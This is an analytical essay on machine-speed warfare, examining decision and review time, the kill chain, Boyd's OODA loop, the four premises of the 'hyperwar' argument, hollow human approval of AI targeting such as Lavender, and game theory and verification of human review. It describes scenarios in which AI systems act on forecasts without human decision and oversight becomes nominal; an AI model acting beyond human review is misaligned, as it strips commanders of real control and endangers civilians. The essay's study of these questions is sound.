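# Machine-Speed Warfare and the Time Left for Human Command

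## Decision time, tempo and command: the basic terms

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which automated systems detect targets, work out responses and in some cases fire faster than a person can follow. Navies and air defence units have relied on such automation for decades, mainly against incoming missiles. More recently, headquarters have begun using AI software to sort intelligence and recommend actions to commanders, though an article in E-International Relations (2022) traces American interest in automating parts of command back to the 1960s. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, set out to build systems that would process combat data and help commanders understand a battle. Some military writers now expect "hyperwar", fighting so fast that a commander can do little except accept the systems' recommendations. Judging that claim requires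 a few basic terms, most of them about time.

Decision time is the time between a person learning that they must decide and the last moment at which their decision can still take effect. Suppose an officer works in an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. Her screen shows a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a road, a software recommendation that a nearby aircraft strike it, and a counter that reads nine minutes. Her decision time is nine minutes, because a later order would reach the aircraft too late to catch the launcher before it drives off.

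She wants to know whether the vehicle is a launcher and who else is near the road. She can ask a drone crew to look, call the ground unit in that sector and have someone check the list of sites that nobody may strike. Suppose this takes seven minutes. That is the review time, the time a competent person needs to check a machine's proposal against information that does not come from that machine. Rereading the software's own confidence score takes only a few seconds, but it doesn't count as review because it gives her no independent information.

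She has time to check before choosing if she has nine minutes, but not if she has four. If she approves anyway, she is deferring to the machine, which means acting on its output without independently judging whether it is right. This is forced deference because she had no time to check. She could also refuse, let the launcher go and accept whatever consequences follow.

### The kill chain and the clock

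The counter on her screen depends on how long each stage of a strike takes. Air forces use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the result of the strike. American airmen have divided it into six steps since the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), describes what happens at each step.

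In the find step, a sensor detects a possible target. Staff then decide whether to treat it as urgent, pass it to planners who work on a slower schedule, keep looking, or drop it. To fix the target, they use more sensors to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They also estimate its "window of vulnerability", the period in which an attack can still reach it. They then track the target, revising that estimate as it moves. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

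The "target" step involves most of the staff work. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders that state when, against whom and how force may be used). They estimate the damage to people and property nearby, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, choose a weapon and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. The approval is also part of this step. *JP 3-60* warns that the step can be slow because it has so many requirements, although staff can begin parts of it during the earlier steps. In the "engage" step, staff send the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it before they fire. The "assess" step starts with a first estimate of what the weapon did.

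The sensor-to-shooter time runs from a sensor detecting a target to a weapon being fired at it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete all six steps of the chain by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq that went from report to impact within about an hour. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Controllers rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, roughly 48 minutes later, and by 3 p.m., at most about 12 minutes after that, its bombs had left a large crater at the target. Despite the speed of the strike, Saddam survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

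For any option that will expire, the time left for deciding is a subtraction. Start the clock when the target first appears. Then:

decision time = moment the option expires − time already spent on sensing and transmission − time needed to execute

If the launcher will stay in place for 20 minutes, detecting and reporting it takes 6, and the aircraft needs 5 to reach and hit it, the officer has 20 − 6 − 5 = 9 minutes to decide.

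Talk of war "speeding up" tends to treat these three quantities as one, though they do not all have the same effect. If the launcher crew stays only 15 minutes, her decision time falls to four minutes, which is less than her review time. But faster sensing and faster weapons on her own side give her more time. If software shortens detection and reporting from six minutes to two, she has 13 minutes instead of nine, provided her superiors do not use the gain to strike sooner. Decision time can also be negative. If the only available weapon needs 15 minutes to arrive, the option expires a minute before she hears of it.

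### The OODA loop and tempo

The kill chain describes one side striking one target. To describe a contest between two sides, military writers usually use the OODA loop, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it in briefings collected in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. The officer observes when she takes in the report about the launcher. She orients when she fits the report into what she already understands about the enemy, the area and her own orders. She decides on a course and acts by sending the order. She then observes the result, and the cycle begins again.

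Boyd thought orientation was the most important of the four because it shapes how a person observes, decides and acts. He described it as a set of images of the world that come from heritage, culture, earlier experience and unfolding events. Two officers can therefore look at the same picture of the launcher, work at the same speed and reach opposite decisions. One suspects a decoy after spending the past week watching aircraft waste bombs on inflatable ones, while the other, without that experience, sees a real launcher.

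Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts the "simple" OODA loop of popular diagrams with the "real" one that Boyd presented in 1995, in which feedback runs between the stages and orientation influences all the others. Johnson also argues that AI cannot reliably replace or even complement people in understanding a strategic situation. He bases this on the nature of war and of machine learning, not on trials of particular systems, so his argument is better evidence about what orientation involves than about what software can now do.

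Boyd's interest in speed came partly from tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. He concluded that a pilot wins in air combat by switching manoeuvres faster than the opponent. He then extended the idea to whole forces, arguing that a force with a faster tempo than its enemy leaves that enemy disoriented and unable to keep up. Tempo here means the rate at which a force acts and adapts relative to its opponent, not the speed of any single step. An army has a low tempo if it can shell a position within a minute of spotting it but takes three weeks to notice that the enemy has stopped using such positions.

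Boyd did not think equipment would solve the problems of command. His briefing on command begins by listing failed exercises and operations and complaining that the institutional response had been more sensors, computers and satellites. He warned that rapidity without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually chaos.

He also treated the OODA loop as equivalent to the whole process of command and control, so the term covers both a pilot's turns, which last seconds, and a headquarters revising its plan over a week. A claim that the loop is shrinking to seconds is therefore hard to assess without knowing whose loop it refers to.

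### Who decides, and when

Armed forces sort their decisions by level. At the tactical level, crews and unit commanders fight individual battles. At the operational level, the commander of a campaign arranges those battles and decides where to concentrate forces, which kinds of target come first, and how much risk to accept. At the strategic level, political leaders and their senior military advisers set the aims of the war and decide whether to widen it or end it. The US Army's main operations manual now lists four levels, splitting the strategic level into national and theatre levels. The boundaries are conceptual, as the US Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* notes, but each level carries particular responsibilities.

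For questions of time, it is more useful to distinguish engagement decisions from command decisions. An engagement decision is a decision whether to fire on a particular target or incoming threat. A command decision concerns the aims, priorities, risks, plans or limits that govern many engagements. Most engagement decisions are tactical, and the most important command decisions are made at higher levels, but there are exceptions. A captain who plans a night attack for her company is making a command decision, while a president who approves a single strike on an enemy leader is making an engagement decision.

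The officer with nine minutes makes an engagement decision within limits set by other people's earlier command decisions. Under *JP 3-60*, the joint force commander decides in advance who may approve strikes on fleeting, high-priority targets and how much danger to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable. In a major campaign, the commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

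Her own decision also involves many people and takes shape over time. The E-International Relations article describes decisions as the outputs of a process, and U.S. Air Force targeting fits that description. In *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planning for targets known early enough normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Staff use a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that emerge after the day's orders have gone out. One team keeps the records of enemy forces current, another develops targets, and another plans the intelligence flights. Lawyers, weather forecasters and logisticians also contribute. Some of these people work far from the fighting. Major General Margaret Woodward, a senior air commander in the 2011 operation over Libya, credited the Air Force Targeting Center with about 75 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the calculations that matched weapons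 to them.

By the time someone gives final approval, many smaller choices have already narrowed the options. The E-International Relations article compares this to a recipe, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dish no matter who eats it. Software used early in the process can change the outcome without altering the final approval step. A military can therefore keep the human signature in place while moving much of the judgment behind it to a machine.

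### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Debates about military automation commonly distinguish between people in, on and out of the loop. The loop here usually means one machine's cycle of selecting and attacking a target, which is narrower than Boyd's loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until she approves. She is on the loop if the system will fire by itself but she can watch and stop it, as the operator of a ship's automatic anti-missile gun may do. She is out of the loop if she cannot intervene once the system is running.

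The effect of running out of decision time depends on the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire without approval, so a slow decision results in a missed target or an unopposed attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless someone intervenes, and the result may be a mistake that nobody stopped in time. With the human out of the loop, people have to exercise any judgment before activation, when they choose the place, the duration and the kinds of target.

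These labels fit weapons better than they fit the software on the officer's screen. That software is a decision aid, which gives a human decision-maker assessments, options or recommendations but does not act. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat the two separately and argue that a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. Decision aids go back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, and newer ones learn from data. The software company Palantir, for example, sells a product called MetaConstellation that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts. The company says it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met.

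In Boyd's terms, as Wood and colleagues describe it, such aids help mainly with observing and orienting, by assembling scattered data into one picture, and then with deciding, by ranking possible courses of action. So although a decision aid doesn't fire weapons, it affects orientation, the step that Boyd believed governs the others.

Forced deference is a problem for decision aids in particular. An autonomous weapon needs no approval once it is running, so there is no one to defer. A decision aid is supposed to let a person judge the recommendation before acting on it. If review time is always longer than decision time and the officer always approves, she is still formally in the loop, but the same targets would be hit if the software controlled the weapon directly.

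## The hyperwar argument, premise by premise

The argument that war will become too fast for human command is older than the current use of the word "hyperwar". Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that coming military systems would be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct. The US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*, published the article and reprinted it ten years later.

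Later writers often use "speed" for two different problems: having too little time to check a target and having too many targets to check at once. The officer in the air operations centre needs seven minutes for her check, so she cannot finish if the missile launcher leaves before then. If eight launchers appear together and each stays within reach for nine minutes, she has time to check only one. Seven more officers could check the rest, as long as they don't all need the same drone crew, but they would not help with a launcher that leaves in under seven minutes.

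### Machines that plan, people who supply intent

John Allen, a retired US Marine general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, gave the argument its present name. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 2017. In the Second World War, "hyperwar" had implied fighting in many theatres across the globe at once. In a later book, Husain and Allen use the word for conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so a full cycle takes almost no time.

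They expect people to give broad direction in war, while machines plan, execute, adapt and make thousands of individual decisions without further human input. A commander might, for example, order her drones to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river before Friday and leave the software to choose where, when and with what. Husain told the defence news site C4ISRNET in August 2017 that commanders could continue to supply intent and that people would still choose whether to start a war. He also thought that firing a weapon might need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict.

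How much that leaves her to decide depends on what counts as intent, which Husain and Allen are less clear about. They write that because software is easy to copy, machines could provide an essentially infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". If that includes strategic decisions, the order about the river could also come from software.

Husain and Allen base part of their case on human fatigue, since people can make only so many decisions before they need rest. They cite research, which they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which judges short of glucose decided appeals wrongly. Fatigue lengthens review time, so a check that takes the officer seven minutes at the start of her shift may take ten at the end, or she may skip it. But armed forces have long dealt with fatigue by replacing tired people with rested ones.

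Husain and Allen's argument from concurrent action is stronger. A small force can beat a larger one if it is more powerful where and when they fight and the enemy cannot reinforce in time. Machines could coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, allowing a force to gather, strike and disperse before help arrives. Husain and Allen argue that such attacks, repeated often enough, would neutralise a much larger enemy and often break its morale.

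In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain sketches how software might plan these attacks. Military planners already use "correlation of forces" calculators, which compare the strength of two sides to predict who would win. Husain would divide the battlefield into cells of space and time and compare the two sides in each one. Suppose 10 drones face 30 equally capable vehicles spread evenly over 10 cells. The vehicles outnumber the drones three to one overall, but if all the drones gather over one cell, they outnumber the three vehicles there by more than three to one until others arrive. An AI would search for the plan in which the smallest force does the most damage with the fewest losses, and it could practise against itself millions of times.

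Choosing where to gather the drones is a command decision because it governs many engagements. The example is therefore the closest Husain comes to showing why commanders, and not only gunners, would lose their role in the fighting. He argues that no human commander could process thousands of fast-changing cells, let alone act on them as fast as a machine. But much of the difficulty is the amount of calculation, which a commander could not do by hand even in a week. She could still use that week to ask whether the vehicles are decoys and whether destroying them would help the campaign.

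Husain concludes that a small force under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a larger conventional one at critical points, and that an enemy with a much slower OODA loop would be unable to respond. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) summarises a talk the two gave for a US Defense Department programme, in which Allen urged American leaders to make quick movement through the loop a central part of their strategy. Opponents would then have to cut their own loops to zero, which would lead to their "moral collapse". If the United States adopted the technology late, it would be the side that was slow to decide and adapt, and that suffered surprises.

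### A point past which people cannot keep up

Some thinkers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reached a similar view. Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese-language plans, articles and technical papers in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She found that these thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. Commanders would then move from being in the loop to being on it, keeping final authority but taking no part in individual decisions.

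AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, influenced much of this thinking. The PLA held high-level seminars on the AI program's win, and one Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. The victory gave these writers a reason to think that software could plan well. But it is weak evidence about speed, because Go players take turns, so a faster player gets no extra moves.

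Kania writes that, as of 2017, the PLA had no agreed body of theory on AI in war, and she does not present the singularity as Chinese policy. She thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. PLA commanders also tend to make decisions themselves, and some bypass intermediate headquarters to direct small units, a practice called "skip-echelon command". Kania thinks commanders who distrust their subordinates may prefer software, or may be just as unwilling to delegate to it.

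### How approval becomes a formality

Allen and Husain's commander hands decisions to machines on purpose. Other writers describe a commander who means to keep them and fails.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, gave the fullest account of that failure in 2024. They criticised the idea, common in the Pentagon, that people working with AI will outperform either alone. They argue that even if people have something to contribute, adding them to a machine-speed system may make the whole worse.

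The first premise of the hyperwar argument is that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and denser networks create more decisions and make them more complex and urgent. The second is that a bottleneck forms wherever a person must approve something. An officer whose check takes seven minutes can complete about eight an hour. If 12 proposals arrive every hour, she falls three or four further behind each hour, however long the targets stay in place. A late approval may also leave the next recommendation out of date.

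In the third step, people improvise to clear the backlog. An officer may bundle decisions, for example by approving 40 strikes as one package whose contents she barely knows. She may accept recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it shows her less information or handles more cases by itself. Hill and Gerras compare her to the heroine of an *I Love Lucy* episode, who hides chocolates in her clothes when a factory conveyor belt moves too fast for her to wrap them. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Likewise, a headquarters that sees no backlog has no reason to slow down.

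Hill and Gerras cite the real case of Lavender, a system Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The debate was still active in 2026, when James Lacey published an essay on it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece from May 2026, restates much of the argument. Software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle runs only at human speed as long as a person decides, and an adversary may not accept that limit. The essay begins with cyber operations, where it considers the pressure greatest and the immediate danger to life smaller.

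The essay then argues that a human reviewer adds little unless she redoes the machine's work, which would leave little reason to have the machine. But checking a proposal often takes much less work than producing it. Software may have searched a month of imagery to find the launcher, while the officer needs only one drone crew to look at it. The essay grants that such a "sanity check" catches some errors, but objects that she still cannot verify the machine's reasoning and that under pressure she may end up only signing off. Where that happens, it recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its task until real review is possible, or acknowledging that the system is autonomous and designing the controls accordingly.

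### The four premises

Put together, these accounts yield an argument with four premises:

1. Automation makes combat unfold too fast for human reaction.
2. The side that completes its decision cycle faster wins, so neither side can afford to slow down.
3. The lack of time holds for command decisions as well as for engagements.
4. A commander without time to review can only accept what the machine proposes.

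The conclusion is that human command becomes nominal. Commanders keep their rank and their signature, but the machine's proposals determine what happens.

The argument needs all four premises. If a slower force could still win, it could take the time to check. If engagements were the only part of war too fast for people, commanders could still set the aims, limits and priorities of an automated battle. The fourth premise also depends on the second, because an officer without time to check can still refuse. She has to accept only if the consequences of refusing are too serious, and the usual reason for thinking they are is that the faster side wins.

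None of these writers sets the argument out in this form, and the main accounts each cover only part of it.

| Account | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Husain | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| PLA thinkers described by Kania | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Hill and Gerras | Yes | In part | Not argued | Yes |
| The Cipher Brief | For some missions | Yes | No | Yes |

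The writers who do most to extend the argument to command expect commanders to delegate openly, so they don't need the fourth premise. The two accounts of hollow approval are mainly about strikes and cyber defence. The Cipher Brief's essay even exempts planning and intelligence analysis, on the grounds that human judgment adds real value there. Hill and Gerras accept a version of the second premise, but they worry that delay disrupts coordination among a force's own machines, whatever the enemy is doing. The full argument therefore combines claims from different writers, and support for one part doesn't necessarily support the rest.

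Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) states the third premise more directly. It reports US strategists' argument that machines must increasingly replace people at senior command levels, because sensors produce too much information and battles that once took days or weeks may take hours or even minutes. Whether a battle takes hours or minutes matters here, because a commander can hold several staff meetings in six hours but probably none in six minutes.

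In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) reject the premise. They expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but think deciding will still require a person on the loop, with judgment and professional experience. They are more worried that fast networks will tempt political and strategic leaders to control small units directly. Leaders who did so would have to meet the deadlines of an engagement, but only because they chose not to leave the decision to the unit's commander.

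The writers also disagree about whether this change is welcome. Allen and Husain mostly treat it as an opportunity that the United States must seize before its rivals do. Husain asks why the country isn't moving faster to "embrace the inevitable". He also sees a humanitarian benefit, since a drone swarm could confirm a target by taking risks that no human crew would accept, then strike it with little explosive. He warns, though, that too little human control, too soon, would compromise safety. He had a commercial interest too, as his company, SparkCognition, developed AI for autonomous aircraft and published the *Hyperwar* book under its own imprint. Hill and Gerras tell a similar story as a warning and write that they "take no pleasure" in it. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) goes further, suggesting that very advanced AI may sideline even human operators.

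The premises are not equally well supported. For the first, Husain mainly cites tests of AI pilots, including work by his own company and a 2020 competition in which an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. For the second, he and Allen offer the reasoning about concentrated force, a set of imagined scenarios and a general appeal to history. Husain says most of the scenarios in their book have come true, citing the drone attack on a Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq as an example. That attack is evidence that drones had become a serious threat, but he does not claim that its planners won by deciding faster than the defenders.

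The third premise has the least support. Husain and Allen move from tactical to strategic decisions in a single sentence, because software is easy to copy. Easy copying would explain how a force could have many machine strategists, but not why its human strategists would run out of time. The fourth premise is supported by testimony from a real war, though it comes from officers reviewing individual targets, not from commanders.

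### What evidence would bear on each premise

The useful evidence for the first premise is timing data from real combat, with sensing, deciding and executing measured separately. The data would support the premise if they included cases in which the time available for a decision fell below the time the officer needed for review. A shorter total time is not enough, because it could come from faster sensing on the officer's own side, which gives her more time to decide.

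Testing the second premise requires comparing forces that differ in decision speed but are otherwise alike. Wargames can do this by delaying one team's decisions and keeping everything else the same. Historical cases are harder to interpret because the faster side has often also had better weapons or training. Battles that the slower side won are especially informative, as are cases in which a fast force acted on a mistake that a short delay would have exposed.

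The premise also claims both that speed wins wars and that neither side will slow down. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because each side may believe that the other is gaining from speed. Kania found PLA researchers closely following American programmes, and Allen and Husain cite adversaries' investments as a reason for the United States to hurry. Such evidence of a race does not show that the faster side wins.

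The third premise depends on whether command decisions have sped up along with engagements. Staff logs could show when a commander learned that she had to choose a main effort or change a limit on strikes, and when the choice would have come too late. If engagement times fell from minutes to seconds while the US Air Force still planned most strikes three or four days ahead, that would count against the premise. If commanders began to miss their own deadlines because the situation changed before they could choose, that would support it.

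A test of the fourth premise must separate a shortage of time from other reasons for approving. An experiment could give people advice that is sometimes wrong, vary how long they have to check it, and let them refuse it. If the premise is right, they will accept more wrong advice when they have less time, even when they are free to refuse. Field reports are harder to interpret. The Lavender user said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent 20 seconds on each. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes, so his account alone does not show whether he lacked time for longer checks, faced pressure to keep up the pace, or saw no reason to look harder.

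Lack of skill can produce the same result. The Cipher Brief's essay describes a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often did not understand the changes they were approving. More time would not have helped them much, so a study of deference has to use reviewers who could catch the error given enough time.

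## When deciding faster gives an advantage

The second premise of the hyperwar argument is that the side with the faster decision cycle wins, so neither side can safely slow down. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. However, he seems to mean the speed of adopting AI, and a force could adopt it early and still take a day to approve a strike.

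### How a faster cycle is supposed to win

Any decision relies on information about the battlefield that gets older from the moment sensors record it. Suppose an enemy gun battery moves every 40 minutes, and the force hunting it needs 60 minutes to get from a sighting to shells on the target. The shells will always land after the battery has left. If the force cuts its cycle to 31 minutes, it can hit the battery whenever it spots the guns within nine minutes of their arrival. The battery's commander planned his stops around the 60-minute cycle, so he is now the one relying on outdated information. He can move the guns more often, but they will then spend less time firing.

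How much the force gains depends on how fast its target changes. Cutting the time from 60 minutes to 31 helps a great deal against this battery. It makes no difference against a bridge, which does not move, and it is not enough against guns that move every 20 minutes.

A force can also keep its information current while leaving the decision to a person. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that staffs tend to observe early in the cycle and then work at human pace, so their assessment may be out of date before anyone acts on it. The paper proposes that machines keep observing throughout, while a person sets the limits and makes the decision. For example, if a drone watched the battery until the shells landed, an officer could cancel or redirect the fire when the guns moved. The paper is about contests over what people believe and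 reports no trial of its design, but the problem it describes is the one a faster cycle is meant to solve.

### Speed without orientation

Many critics think military writers expect Boyd's loop to explain too much. Johnson collects their objections that the loop adds little outside air combat, is of little use for understanding nuclear brinkmanship or insurgency, and is hard to test. Boyd's defenders reply that he meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, not as a tested model of victory. That is a fair defence of Boyd, but it doesn't support the second premise, because an analogy can't show that the faster side wins.

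Johnson worries that "rapid looping" will draw attention to tactical gains and away from questions that speed does not help answer, such as when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. He adds that machine-learning predictions get worse when data are sparse or when someone has tampered with them, as an enemy has every reason to do.

White (2026), a deputy director at the US Army War College, argues that automation is turning the loop into a one-way path. First, software merges observing and orienting into near-instant recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, it forecasts what the enemy will do. Finally, it acts on a forecast as soon as its confidence score passes a preset threshold, with no human decision in between. White calls the result a "predict-act" vector and thinks limited versions are already in service, including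 the Phalanx anti-missile gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

These examples support the wider claim less than they seem to. Phalanx predicts where a missile will be a moment later, and physics limits where the missile can go. But an enemy commander can change his plan once he suspects that someone has forecast it.

White does not want to stop the change, but he warns that a system can predict an event without understanding why it would happen. An enemy who works out what triggers the system can feed it false signals and get a predictable response. For example, a force whose software mistakes inflatable decoys for launchers, and which fires one missile per cycle, wastes one missile an hour on a 60-minute cycle, nearly two on a 31-minute cycle and nearly three on a 21-minute cycle. Assessing its strikes faster could help the force discover the decoys sooner, but only if a person or some part of the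 system can reclassify them.

A reader replying beneath White's article argues that what White calls recognition is only better-filtered observation, and that orientation, in Boyd's sense, includes the willingness to discard a mental model that has stopped working. The reader also objects to treating a confidence score as a neutral measurement, since the score carries assumptions about the enemy that people built into the training data months or years earlier. A score of 98% may mean that an object closely resembles past launchers, but a good decoy would also resemble them.

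### What removing the human saves

Even when speed helps, the human may not be what slows the force down. In a 60-minute cycle, for example, analysis might take 30 minutes, human deliberation 10, and movement and fire 20. If software cut the analysis to one minute, the cycle would take 31 minutes. Removing the human would then save 10 minutes, or 32% of the remaining time.

If movement and fire instead take 300 minutes because the force has to bring up artillery by road, the cycle lasts 311 minutes with the same one-minute analysis. Removing the human saves 10 minutes, or 3%.

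The rule is that removing a step saves only that step's share of the whole cycle:

share saved = deliberation ÷ (analysis + deliberation + movement and fire)

This rule, a close relative of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, explains why pressure on the human grows as the machines improve. In the original cycle, deliberation took 10 minutes of 60, or 17%. After the software arrived, deliberation's share nearly doubled, although the officer was no slower. The pressure should be weak when other steps take much longer than deliberation. If trucks and guns take five hours to get into place, a commander gains very little by handing her ten minutes of deliberation to a machine. She may gain nothing, because she could often deliberate while the guns are on the road.

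Rejecting a bad proposal saves the time the force would have spent carrying it out. The calculation so far leaves out this saving. Suppose one in three machine proposals is wrong, the officer catches every error, and the force can pursue only one target at a time. In the short cycle, three proposals take 63 minutes without her review and 73 minutes with it (31 + 31 + 11), since the rejected one stops before movement and fire. The force makes two good strikes either way, but without her review it also makes a bad one.

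Under these assumptions, review adds no time overall once the error rate reaches the deliberation time divided by the time for movement and fire. This threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or half of all proposals, in the short cycle and 10 ÷ 300, or about one proposal in 30, in the long one. Real reviewers miss some errors and reject some good proposals, so the true thresholds are higher. The calculation also excludes the harm that a wrong strike does.

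### The race as a game

The second half of the premise is that neither side can slow down even if both would like to. To test this with game theory, suppose two opponents, A and B, each choose whether to keep human review or remove it. A's best reply is whichever choice leaves A better off, given what B does. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under four views of what review is worth. B's rankings are the same with the roles swapped.

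| Game | Both keep review | Only A removes it | Only B removes it | Both remove it | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Remove, whatever B does |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Do what B does |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Do the opposite of B |
| Review pays for itself | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Keep, whatever B does |

Only the prisoner's dilemma fully supports the premise. Each side does better by removing review whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, presents autonomous weapons as this kind of game. A defence minister and a rival could both accept a verifiable limit and keep rough parity, but each would do best by racing ahead alone, and if both race, they get a dangerous and expensive competition. The payoffs were chosen to fit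 the game, so the scenario illustrates the premise but isn't evidence for it.

Whether two real armies face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much removing the human shortens the cycle. The dilemma is plausible when removal shortens it by 32% and the machine is rarely wrong. If removal shortens it by only 3% and unreviewed strikes hit friendly troops, human review is probably worth the delay.

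In 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described something closer to the trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things "faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would delegate more without waiting to see what its competitor did.

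Verification helps in some of these games more than in others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race to build superintelligent AI, notes that verification leaves the payoffs as they were and changes only what each side knows. In a trust dilemma that can be enough. If the numbers in the table measure how much each outcome is worth, and A thinks there is a probability *q* that B is keeping review, then:

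- keeping review is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*
- removing it is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Keeping review is the better choice when *q* is above one half, so an inspection that raised A's estimate from 40% to 90% would change what A should do.

In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by removing review even when it is certain that B has kept its own, so an agreement also has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for removing review while the other side keeps it would be enough, because the violator would then get less than the 3 points it gets when both keep review. The prospect of retaliation might also work. If B responds by removing its own review, A gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. Retaliation deters A only if B finds out reasonably soon.

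It is hard to verify whether a rival's weapons are autonomous. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical, since the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. No state would let a rival inspect that software, and an operator could change the setting back minutes after an inspection. They suggest fitting weapons with sealed recorders, which they call "glass boxes", to log the data passing between each weapon and its human operators. An international body could then ask for the records after a suspicious attack. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats verification of military AI as fundamentally impossible. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that inspections thorough enough to be convincing may expose military secrets, in which case a state may prefer an arms race to being inspected.

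Human review is even harder to verify than human control. A recorder could show that an officer pressed "approve" and how long she took, but not that she had checked anything. If every approval came within 20 seconds and a real check took seven minutes, inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control of their own weapons. This could make sense because, in all four games in the table, A is better off when B keeps review, whatever A does.

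### When two automated forces meet

Chicken describes the case in which each side does best if it alone automates and worst if both do. Altmann and Sauer make the main argument for fearing the outcome in which both automate. They imagine a severe crisis in which two opponents have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close together. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and either side may lose its swarm if it waits. A malfunction, a sudden movement or sun glint that resembles a rocket flame could set off a counterattack. The other swarm would then respond to a real attack, and fighting could spread before anyone had decided to start it.

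Neither side could test this interaction beforehand, because it depends on the enemy's software as well as its own. Altmann and Sauer compare it with Cold War false alarms, in which officers had time to check because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. They also cite civilian cases in which algorithms drove each other to absurd results, including the stock-market crash of May 2010 and a biology textbook that two sellers' pricing programs pushed to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The textbook is a weak parallel because its price took weeks to climb, and people had plenty of time to step in but weren't watching.

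The argument holds only if both sides have such weapons, both have given software the authority to attack, and their forces are close together. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not work against an opponent without such weapons. Distance matters because two swarms 100 kilometres apart, each flying towards the other at 100 kilometres an hour, would take half an hour to meet even if both had launched within a millisecond. Distance delays cyber attacks much less.

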